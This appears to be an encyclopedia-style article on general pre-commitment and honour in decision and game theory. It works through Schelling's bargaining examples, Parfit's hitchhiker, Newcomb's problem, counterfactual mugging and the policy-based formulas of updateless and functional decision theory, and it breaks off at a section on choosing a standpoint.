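# General pre-commitment and honour in decision and game theory

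## Committing in advance to choices one cannot foresee

Pre-commitment means fixing a later choice in advance, so that one makes it even if another option then looks better. Savers do this when they lock money away, as do commanders who burn the bridge behind their own army. General pre-commitment is a single commitment to act in every case, foreseen or not, as one would have wished to be committed to act. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and partly to game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Honour can be understood as a reliable disposition, recognisable by others, to keep one's word and answer wrongs even when one would gain by cheating. Understood this way, it looks much like a general pre-commitment that people adopted long before anyone had a theory of it.

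Suppose a friend tells you a secret that you could sell for a good price without your friend ever finding out. Or suppose you and a comrade work in a place with almost no police, and a man kills your comrade. Hunting down the killer is dangerous, won't bring your comrade back and earns you nothing. An honourable person keeps the secret and goes after the killer, even though both acts are a loss if you count only the consequences of each choice.

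In both cases you benefit from other people's expectation that you will follow through, but following through leaves you worse off. Your friend confided in you because she expected you to keep quiet. While your comrade lived, you were both protected because anyone who thought of attacking one of you had to expect the other to retaliate. By the time you have to choose, you have already had the benefit. If other people can tell that you would refuse to follow through for that reason, they won't confide in you, and potential killers won't fear you.

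### Threats and promises

The modern account of such commitments begins with *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by the economist Thomas Schelling, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory.

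In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse, because the seller responds to the options that remain.

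A threat also needs commitment to be credible when the threatener would rather not carry it out. In a textbook example, one firm holds a market and a rival considers entering. If the rival stays out, it earns 4 and the incumbent earns 10. If the rival enters, each firm earns 3 if the incumbent fights and 6 if it doesn't. The incumbent would like to threaten a fight, but once the rival has entered, the incumbent earns more by not fighting. The rival can foresee this, so it enters to earn 6 rather than 4. If the incumbent could bind itself to fight, the rival would expect only 3 from entering and would stay out, and the incumbent would earn 10 without having to fight.

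In backward induction, or backward reasoning, game theorists work out what a self-interested player would do at the last move, treat that as fixed, and then consider the move before. A threat or promise is credible if the other party has good reason to believe that the speaker will carry it out. Among players who reason backwards, it is credible only if carrying it out would be the speaker's best choice when the time comes. A bare threat of revenge is not credible to such players, because carrying it out would harm the threatener. Schelling remarked that a threatener might pretend to want revenge so much that it outweighs this harm, but he thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

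Promises fail in the same way. Schelling pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued helps corporations borrow, because nobody would lend to a company without it. In his starkest example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Once free, however, the prisoner would have every reason to talk, so the promise is worthless even though both men need it to be credible. Schelling suggested that the prisoner do something in front of the kidnapper that he could be blackmailed for. This would be unnecessary if the kidnapper could recognise that the prisoner was honourable and would keep his promise.

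A promise that works has to be kept every time, so the keeper of secrets bears the burden of the commitment whenever he is trusted. A threat has to be carried out only if it fails to deter, so a perfectly reliable avenger whom everyone recognises as one might never have to avenge anybody. Once deterrence has failed, as Schelling noted, both sides would gain from undoing the threat.

Repeated dealings make commitment easier. According to Schelling, many agreements hold because each party expects future bargains to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. He also held that someone with an audience can pledge his reputation, but only where others can observe the outcome. They cannot do so when, for example, a secret changes hands quietly. The hard cases for a theory of commitment are those in which the cheat has no audience and expects no further dealings.

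### Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem

Two stories have become the standard tests for such cases. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver for miles and offers her a large reward, payable at his home, if she takes him there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit called "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. He knows this and the driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

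Deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argued that a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man would have to be trustworthy already, or become so.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a later version with higher stakes, in which the traveller dies if left behind. His death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and is therefore a predictor, meaning anyone who acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, with some stated accuracy. Travellers who would pay nearly always get the lift, while the others nearly always die.

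The other story is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) retells it with a superintelligence named Omega, which sets down two boxes and leaves. You may take both boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only B; otherwise it is empty. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

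| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what is already settled. The contents of box B are settled, so if the chance that B is full is *p*, taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle behind this argument, which is that you should not choose an act if you know it leaves you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

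Under evidential decision theory, the agent weighs each payoff by its probability given that he performs the act, and so treats his own choice as evidence. If Omega is right 99% of the time, taking only B is worth $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000), while taking both is worth $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000). With these payoffs, taking only B is better at any accuracy above 50.05%, so the argument does not need a superhuman predictor.

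Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% only one. By that measure, Yudkowsky overstated the agreement when he wrote in 2008 of a dominant consensus in favour of taking both.

In the analysis in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, though, both causal and evidential decision theory lead to the traveller's death in the desert. Once in town, a causal decision theorist would keep his money because paying cannot affect whether he got there. An evidential decision theorist would also keep it, because he can already see that he is in town and paying would give him no further evidence of that. Each can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly say that he will pay.

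The evidential theorist takes only box B in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay the driver, because of what he has seen in each case. Box B is opaque, so taking it alone is still good news about what is inside, whereas the traveller already knows that he was rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and they hold that leaving the $1,000 there is exactly equivalent to paying the driver. Similarly, your friend has already told you her secret, so keeping it now neither causes her to have trusted you nor gives you new evidence about whether she did.

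### From single devices to one disposition

Almost everyone agrees that the people in these stories would do well to bind themselves beforehand. Yudkowsky observes that even causal decision theorists accept this for Newcomb's problem, because committing to take one box before Omega examines you causes the million to be there. It may therefore seem that Schelling's devices are enough, and that the traveller should have signed a contract before he set out.

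You can commit yourself in this way only if you foresee the case, some device fits it, and the other party can see, before acting, that you have used the device. The traveller did not know that his car would break down, and there is no notary in the desert. Omega makes its prediction before you have heard of the boxes. You cannot post a bond against selling a secret that nobody has told you yet, or burn a bridge in front of a killer you have never met. Schelling called it a remarkable fact that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to take on commitments. A contract can also be undone. In the example of the house, the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum for the buyer's release.

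A general commitment to do whatever is best for oneself is too vague to guide choices one cannot foresee, because people dispute which choice is best. The commitment must also specify the standpoint from which to judge this. Keeping the $1,000 is best for the traveller judged from the town, but judged from the desert, he is better off being someone who will hand it over.

Suppose you expect to meet problems like Newcomb's but do not know what form they will take. Yudkowsky said that you would then want to become an agent whose disposition generally does well on such problems, and he asked what that disposition looks like and whether it can be specified formally. He answered that it can, and that he had worked out a theory, but that writing it up would take a small book, which he had shelved. In a 2015 note he pointed to his *Timeless Decision Theory* and to the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless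 decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that was best before an observation and keeps to it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares came close to describing general pre-commitment explicitly in 2017, when they said that followers of their proposed theory always act as they would have precommitted to act.

*Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the reference pages of the LessWrong forum, separates two things that a commitment has to do. It wins the million if Omega can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent follows through. Bets and contracts help with both, but on this account a settled disposition that others can read would do just as well.

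The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the quarrel between decision theories and the seemingly magical powers in Newcomb's problem were serious distractions. He proposed starting the conversation over from a simple example of an ordinary commitment, such as punishment, which raises the same issue. There is a good case for this, since a man deciding whether to avenge his comrade faces the whole difficulty without an alien predictor. In an economic analysis of Newcomb's problem, Weber (2016) also draws analogies between it and the commitment problem.

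Even in the ordinary case, Hanson's advice involves a predictor, though a fallible and familiar one. A classical game theorist will say that in a one-off game where nobody can read anyone's mind, punishing in order to be known as a punisher makes no sense. If it does make sense, somebody was forming expectations about the punisher, and the model has to include that person and how good their guesses are. A friend who chose to confide in you is a predictor of this kind. Critch writes in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* that it is sometimes rational to act in ways that deserve such a person's trust, solely to have deserved it in the past.

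### Six tests for a finished rule

"Act as you would have wished to be committed to act" is still a slogan. It would have to pass six tests to count as a finished rule.

1. It gives a verdict in cases that nobody foresaw. A list of promises, however long, fails this test, and so does any rule that falls silent when the traveller's car breaks down.

2. The verdict is unique. People wish for different commitments at different times and with different beliefs, and the traveller's wishes change between the desert and the town. A rule that supports both answers leaves him free to pick the cheaper one.

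3. Having the rule pays. This depends on whom one is likely to meet. Schwarz discusses a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million to anyone it believes to be disposed to take both boxes, so that people with the opposite disposition lose. He sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. If he is right, no fixed disposition towards Newcomb's boxes wins against every possible predictor, and a claim that the rule pays must say in what surroundings.

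4. An agent can actually follow it. Parfit's traveller would be better off trustworthy, and seeing this does not make him so. The rule must also still move the agent at the cash machine, when the benefit is behind him.

5. Others can recognise it. Schelling advised anyone who makes a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out, since the other side will notice any loophole. A rule for unforeseen cases consists largely of judgement, so the breadth that the first test asks for may well cost it credibility.

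6. It survives others adopting it. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever makes the first firm offer there wins. But if the parties bargain by post, a buyer can bind himself to $16,000 while the seller's letter, already signed, binds her to $19,000, and then there is no sale at all.

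## Writing the rule as a policy

In an online discussion in 2010, one participant announced a standing commitment to act as if they had already made every commitment they now wished they had made. The example was a repeated game in which two players can each cooperate or cheat in every round. One player cheats and says his finger slipped. Punishing him can't change that round, but a player who forgives slips will face many more of them. The other player therefore wishes she had committed to punishing slips, and under the rule she punishes this one. A teacher whose student hands in a paper late after a death in the family accepts it under the same rule. She doesn't wish she had committed to refusing it, because hardly any student would cause a death to get an extension.

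Both verdicts seem right, and they reflect a useful test, which is to accept an excuse only if you would be content to accept it every time. But the rule isn't yet a definition, because of the word "wish". Someone who has just read the lottery results wishes he had committed himself to buying ticket 417. Parfit's traveller, at the cash machine with his life already saved, wishes he had no commitment to pay. Each is using information he could not have had when the commitment would have been useful.

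The rule also doesn't specify which commitments to compare. A player could commit to punishing every slip, every slip but the first, or every slip except those by people who look really upset, and her wish may depend on which of these she has thought of. The rule also doesn't determine what would have happened under each commitment, which in the traveller's case means how the driver would have reacted.

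### From wishes to a formula

The formal version compares policies. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An observation here includes everything the agent has seen and remembers when choosing, such as an excuse and the expression of the person giving it. The teacher's policy has one entry for "late, bereaved" and another for "late, overslept".

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the rule for choosing among policies as a formula:

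*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), summed over every history *E*

- *f* is a policy, that is, a function that takes each possible observation *x* to an action *f*(*x*).
- *E* is a history, meaning one complete way in which things might go, including the parts that the agent never sees.
- *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, a number for how good it is by the agent's own values.
- *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would be the history if the agent followed *f*. For any one policy, these probabilities add up to 1.
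- *EU*(*f*) is the expected utility of the policy, which is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities.

The agent calculates *EU*(*f*) for every policy *f* and picks the one with the highest value, *f*\*. When it observes *x*, it does *f*\*(*x*). The rule is updateless because the agent evaluates policies using the beliefs it held before observing anything, and uses the observation only to look up its action in *f*\*.

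An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because the best policy can assign different actions to different observations, such as carrying an umbrella in rain but not in sunshine. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, that fraction is 4/9, the same answer that ordinary updating gives.

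The difficult part of the formula is *M*, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition". He assumed that the agent had one because he regarded uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts as an open problem.

### The hitchhiker in numbers

Suppose being left in the desert is worth 0, being rescued is worth 1,000,000 and paying the driver costs 1,000. Let *r* be the probability that the driver forecasts correctly, which is the same whether the traveller is a payer or a refuser. The traveller makes a choice only in town, so there are two policies, paying and refusing.

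If his policy is to pay, the driver takes him with probability *r*, and his expected utility is *r* × 999,000. If his policy is to refuse, she takes him only when she misjudges him, and his expected utility is (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000. At *r* = 0.9, paying yields 899,100 and refusing yields 100,000. With the 99% accuracy in *Functional Decision Theory*, the figures are 989,010 and 10,000. The policies have equal expected utility when *r* × 999,000 = (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000, so *r* = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. Paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy is above that threshold, which is very slightly better than a coin toss.

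The threshold is this low because the fare is so small compared with the value of the rescue. If the fare cost him half of what the rescue was worth, the driver would have to be right two-thirds of the time before paying became the better policy. At nine-tenths, she would have to be right about 91% of the time. If she picks up everyone she meets, refusing is better at any fare, however well she judges character. The better policy depends on how much more likely she is to take a payer than a refuser. At the original fare, the payer's chance of a lift has to be about 1.001 times the refuser's.

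Once he is in town, the traveller knows that she took him. If he updates on this and then compares acts, paying leaves him with 999,000 and refusing with 1,000,000. Comparing policies instead of acts makes no difference if he updates first, because updating gives probability 0 to every history in which he stays in the desert. He is then certain of rescue under either policy, and refusing is still better by 1,000.

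| Policy | Value before the driver decides (*r* = 0.9) | Value in town, after updating |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 899,100 | 999,000 |
| Refuse in town | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The left-hand column includes the nine in ten refusers whom the driver leaves behind. Those cases are the only reason to pay, and the traveller excludes them when he updates on having been picked up.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a general reason for choosing the policy first. An agent who chooses among policies can always choose to do, at each observation, whatever an updating agent would do there, but the updating agent cannot always do what the policy chooser would. Choosing a policy therefore never does worse and sometimes does better, judged by the agent's beliefs before the observation. Someone who thinks that only the traveller's present beliefs should guide him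 will object that he is already in town and about to give up 1,000 for nothing.

### Whether "commitment" adds anything to "strategy"

Game theorists call a complete plan a "strategy". One objection to general pre-commitment is that it is trivial, because being committed in every possible case is the same as having a strategy. On this view, everyone who acts has one, so the word "commitment" adds nothing.

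For a large class of problems this is correct. The expected utility of a policy can be split up by observation:

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *f*) × *V*(*x*, *f*), summed over every observation *x*

Here *P*(*x* | *f*) is the chance of observing *x* if the agent follows *f*, and *V*(*x*, *f*) is the expected utility in that case. Suppose that the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, and that what happens after *x* depends only on the action taken at *x*. Then the agent can maximise each term of the sum separately, and the best action for the policy to assign to *x* is the best act after updating on *x*. For example, a policy about carrying umbrellas doesn't change the chance of rain, so the best policy recommends the same acts as deciding case by case.

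The best plan may not prescribe the best act when either condition fails. The hitchhiker's case violates the condition about chances, because his chance of being in town is *r* if he would pay there and 1 − *r* if he would not. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about a coin toss, violates the other condition, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, took an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen that makes the difference easy to see. Give the moves plain names and it runs as follows. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column sees this and then either shares or grabs. If Row trusts, sharing gives Row 4 and Column 3, while grabbing gives Row 1 and Column 4. If Row plays safe, sharing gives Row 3 and Column 1, while grabbing gives each of them 2. Whatever Row has done, Column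 earns 1 more by grabbing. Column has four policies, and if Row can tell which one Column follows, they turn out like this:

| Column's policy | Row's best reply | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grab | Play safe | 2 | 2 |
| Always share | Trust | 4 | 3 |
| Share if trusted, otherwise grab | Trust | 4 | 3 |
| Grab if trusted, otherwise share | Play safe | 3 | 1 |

All four are strategies, so saying that Column has a strategy doesn't distinguish between them. A Column who picks the best act on each occasion has the strategy in the top row and earns 2. To earn 3, Column needs commitment as well as a strategy, which means holding to a plan that includes sharing with someone who has already trusted, even though sharing is not the best act at that point.

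The table also shows that the formula fails the requirement of a unique answer. Two policies tie at 3, and they differ only in how Column responds to safe play, which Row never chooses against either of them. If Row plays safe anyway, the formula does not determine how Column should respond. One fix is to give every observation at least a small probability. If Row might play safe by mistake, Column does better by grabbing in response, which yields 2 rather than 1, and this breaks the tie.

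Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with a very large gap between plan and act. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the investor's choice finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. He explains all of this in the letter. An evidential decision theorist who receives it reasons that paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. It therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays.

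Before any letter arrives, a payer can expect to lose more than a refuser. A payer receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million plus 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. A refuser loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. A causal decision theorist correctly refuses even without a policy, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An evidential decision theorist saves $99.6 million on average by choosing the policy in advance.

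### What to hold fixed when imagining a different choice

An agent follows only one policy, but *M*(*f*, *E*) also requires probabilities for what would happen under all the others. Applying it therefore requires an account of what else changes when one imagines a different choice. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes this to be the central disagreement between decision theories, which agree that one should maximise expected utility but disagree about what else changes with the option. The main versions of the rule differ as follows, with causal decision theory for comparison.

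| Theory | What one imagines changing | What one holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The physical act | Everything the act does not cause, including past predictions |
| Timeless | The output of the computation that decides | Everything that does not depend on that output |
| Updateless | The whole policy | The beliefs from before any observation |
| Functional | The output of the decision function, for one input or for all | Everything that does not depend on that function |
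| Cohesive | A strategy for all decision problems | The agent's initial beliefs and initial values |
| Disposition-based | The disposition to choose | The past, up to a chosen critical point |

In timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's extension of the causal theory, the agent regards its decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere. Two calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. If you imagine this sum having a different answer, you have to imagine that answer on both displays. Similarly, an accurate predictor has worked out what your reasoning leads to, so when you imagine your reasoning ending differently, you should imagine a different prediction too.

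The agent doesn't treat everything that correlates with its choice this way. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, against 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups, although chewers as a whole die far more often than non-chewers. The gene isn't a prediction of anyone's reasoning, so a timeless agent holds it fixed and chews.

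Even a causal decision theorist would commit in advance to taking one box but, as Yudkowsky points out, would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum. Asking "what would you have wished to be committed to?" therefore distinguishes cases with a predictor from cases with a mere correlation, even for someone who rejects the timeless theory.

A timeless agent still chooses an action for the state of knowledge it is in, whereas an updateless agent chooses a policy, the whole function from states of knowledge to actions. Dai's original version was halfway between these. It ignored the observation when assigning probabilities but considered one entry of the policy at a time. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if one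 says "A" and the other says "B". Neither copy can work out its best answer without knowing the policy's entry for the other. Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, is the formula given earlier, and it compares whole assignments such as "1 says A, 2 says B". Two assignments are equally good, so the copies must also break ties in the same way.

Functional decision theory combines features of both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that asks which output of its decision function, given its inputs, would have the best results. When the agent learns something, it asks about the output for a different input, but does not rule out the histories in which it would have learned something else. This is why it still pays at the cash machine. The equations in the main text range over actions. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over policies, though they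 say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. According to Soares, Dai does not endorse the causal-style diagrams they rely on, and hopes to get the same answers by conditioning on logical facts the agent is uncertain about.

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar rule that doesn't mention computations. An agent should perform the act prescribed by the strategy with the highest expected utility on the agent's initial beliefs and values. Meacham calls this "committal" decision theory in his draft, and Barnett's thesis uses the name "cohesive". A strategy for Meacham takes a whole decision problem, consisting of the agent's current beliefs, current values and available acts, and returns an act. What the agent has learned therefore still affects what it does, but not which strategy is best. The theory has causal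 and evidential forms, so it specifies which beliefs to use but leaves open what the agent should treat as changing with its choice.

Disposition-based decision theory evaluates an act by the disposition it comes from. In David Gauthier's 1986 version, a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, found important problems in Gauthier's formulation and repaired it. His theory compares dispositions from a critical point in time, and the choice of point matters. If a predictor studied the world before the agent was born, a critical point within the agent's lifetime comes too late to affect the prediction. A defender can choose an earlier point and speak of the dispositions of whatever produced the agent, but "disposition" then means little more than a tendency of the world to turn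 out a certain way.

### When choosing a policy is not enough

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ideas that these theories combine. In its notation, a causal decision theorist maximises E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*], which is the expected utility of setting the decision *D* to the act *d*, given the observations. A functional decision theorist maximises E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)], where *D̃* is the rule that produces the decision. The second formula doesn't condition on the observations, and it sets the rule rather than the act. The functional theorist also counts a rule's logical consequences among its effects, such as what an identical program would do elsewhere.

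MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a causal theorist who dropped the observations and changed nothing else would also leave the $1,000 behind. The same change is enough in the hitchhiker's case, provided his policy is in place before the driver looks at him, because the policy then causes her forecast in the ordinary way.

Logical consequences matter when the other party's behaviour does not causally depend on the agent's policy. For example, two identical programs must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs have nothing to observe before acting, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. If they follow causal decision theory and each assigns probability *p* to the other cooperating,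 each expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Both therefore defect, and each gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein asked what general pre-commitment a causal agent would make if it could rewrite itself. Before being copied, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the rewriting causes both copies to cooperate. Afterwards it would not, because it regards the other copy as beyond its influence. Its general pre-commitment at any time *t* would be to do well against predictions that depend causally on what it does from *t* onwards, and to keep treating earlier predictions as settled.

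The starting date causes a problem when a forecast relies on earlier information. In a case called retro blackmail, a researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. He can release a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each, and the agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He releases it only if the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. It would benefit from becoming a refuser, because he could foresee the change from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent considers his forecast independent of anything it does now, and calculates that paying is cheaper if the virus comes. By that calculation, it could be worth $49 million to the agent to prevent anyone from turning it into a refuser. A policy version of causal decision theory also pays the researcher.

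Updateless and functional agents refuse if *M* connects their policy to the researcher's forecast in the right way. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to make that connection. Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt, in which the agent searches for mathematical proofs of the form "if my program chooses this policy, this outcome follows". This method gives the right answer in retro blackmail, but it can go badly wrong because in logic a false assumption implies everything. Suppose a program can only output "low", in a setting where "high" would be worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", so one can also prove that outputting "medium" would be worth 3, and the search may select "medium" as the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares also described working out such dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

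### Too many policies to compare

The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible observations. If each observation consists of five yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible observations. With two actions available for each, there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 policies. A computer that evaluated a million policies a second would need about 72 minutes to compare them. A sixth yes-or-no fact would raise the number of policies to 2⁶⁴, and the same computer would need more than 580,000 years.

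This means nobody can follow the formula literally, but it can still correctly define the best policy. A commenter under Dai's post pictured a program's creator with unlimited time, who fills in a giant table with the best output for every input. The program only has to return the entry for the input it actually received, and it can often find that entry without the rest of the table. When the chances and payoffs for one observation don't depend on the action chosen for another, the 32 entries are 32 separate choices between two actions. Only entries that a predictor or another copy ties together need to be chosen jointly. The traveller's full policy also covers what he eats for breakfast, but he can choose that separately because it doesn't affect the driver's decision.

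People mostly manage with coarse policies such as "repay anyone who rescues me". These are easy to use and easy for others to recognise, but they give some bad verdicts. In the discussion of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post about whether a good disposition makes the acts that flow from it rational, one participant said that a disposition to ignore threats is good, but that it would be better to make an exception for threats that plainly result from an accidental mental glitch, since giving in to those doesn't encourage anyone to make threats. The bereaved student is a similar exception. Each such exception makes the policy more specific, but also gives some people a reason to pretend that it applies to them.

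The size of the list is arguably a smaller problem than the observations missing from it. A policy has no entry for an observation outside the set it was defined on, but the rule was supposed to cover cases that nobody foresaw. Dai's answer was to let the input be any string of data, standing for all the agent's memories and senses. No observation then falls outside the set, and the agent works out each entry when it needs it. On this reading, an agent who meets a complete surprise asks what the best policy would have prescribed for it. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having had to consider them all beforehand. The rule then has the right form for unforeseen cases, but the agent must still judge how likely the surprise was, using beliefs that may never have included it.

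### Adding pre-commitment to an existing program

One might claim that any decision program can easily be given a pre-commitment version. The new version ranks policies in the way the original ranks acts, using the agent's beliefs from before the observation. The agent then performs the act that the top-ranked policy assigns to what it has seen. Soares and Fallenstein do this to causal decision theory in a sentence, and Meacham gets both his causal and his evidential versions by changing one term in a formula. Barnett develops a policy-based causal theory at length, and argues that ranking policies without regard to later observations becomes a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances.

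For programs that weigh outcomes by probability and value, the claim is right that the new version is easy to write down, but running it is not so easy, for the reasons of size already given. The new version also has the faults of the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a pre-commitment version of that rule would choose whichever policy comes first in the alphabet. Retro blackmail shows that the causal program still pays people who read its code before it pre-committed.

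The recipe can't be applied to some programs. A thermostat turns on the heating below a certain temperature, but it has no beliefs about what else might have happened and no ranking of outcomes, so there is no commitment it would have wished for. A more sophisticated program may have beliefs and values but overwrite its beliefs whenever it learns something, which erases the earlier beliefs the recipe requires. A person can also ask why they should follow a plan now just because it looked best earlier. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats following the plan as something like cooperation with one's past self.

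Meacham says that his rule needs no willpower, foresight or actual past commitment, because it assigns acts to decision problems as the standard theories do. It does need the agent's initial beliefs. The traveller can supply these easily because he remembers what he thought in the desert an hour ago. This is much harder for someone who has never been without evidence and cannot say what they would have believed without any.

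## Choosing the standpoint from which past wishes are judged

"Would have wished" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a standpoint, meaning the beliefs and values used to judge which commitment the agent would have wished for. The hitchhiker's calculation uses the beliefs he had in the desert an hour ago, while Meacham's rule uses the beliefs an agent started out with. There are at least four candidate standpoints: the moment before the case arose, the day the agent adopted the rule, the agent's earliest beliefs, and an idealised ignorance that the agent never had. The hitchhiker would probably pay under any of them, but in other cases the answer depends on which one is chosen.

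### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test is a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009). Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest and predicts accurately. You will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

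| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If *p* is the prior probability of heads, the policy of paying is worth *p* × $10,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100. At even odds this is $4,950. The policy breaks even at *p* = 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, so you would wish to be a payer even if you gave heads only a 1% chance. Once you have seen tails, the probability of heads is 0, and paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing.

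The traveller who pays his driver has had his life saved, but the person who pays Omega has received nothing and never will. Nesov also ruled out two easy justifications for paying. You can't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 unless you paid, because you learn of the game only after the toss. You also have little reason to pay for the sake of other versions of yourself who saw heads in other branches of a quantum multiverse, because Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

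One commenter gave an everyday version. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left when its van reaches your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. The commenter asked whether you owe Bob $100. Two people replied that they would pay, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others objected that you have a friendship with Bob to look after and may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from a neighbour he didn't expect to repay him, a condition that Omega's offer depends on.

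A symmetrical variant strengthens the case for judging from before the toss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead either way, while someone who always refuses, because he already knows the result, gets nothing. In Nesov's version the payer comes out ahead only on heads, so a person who has seen tails can still object that the benefit goes to someone who doesn't exist.

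### The moment before the case arose

This is the natural standpoint for the hitchhiker because he has to set aside only the fact that the driver took him. He still knows what sort of driver she was.

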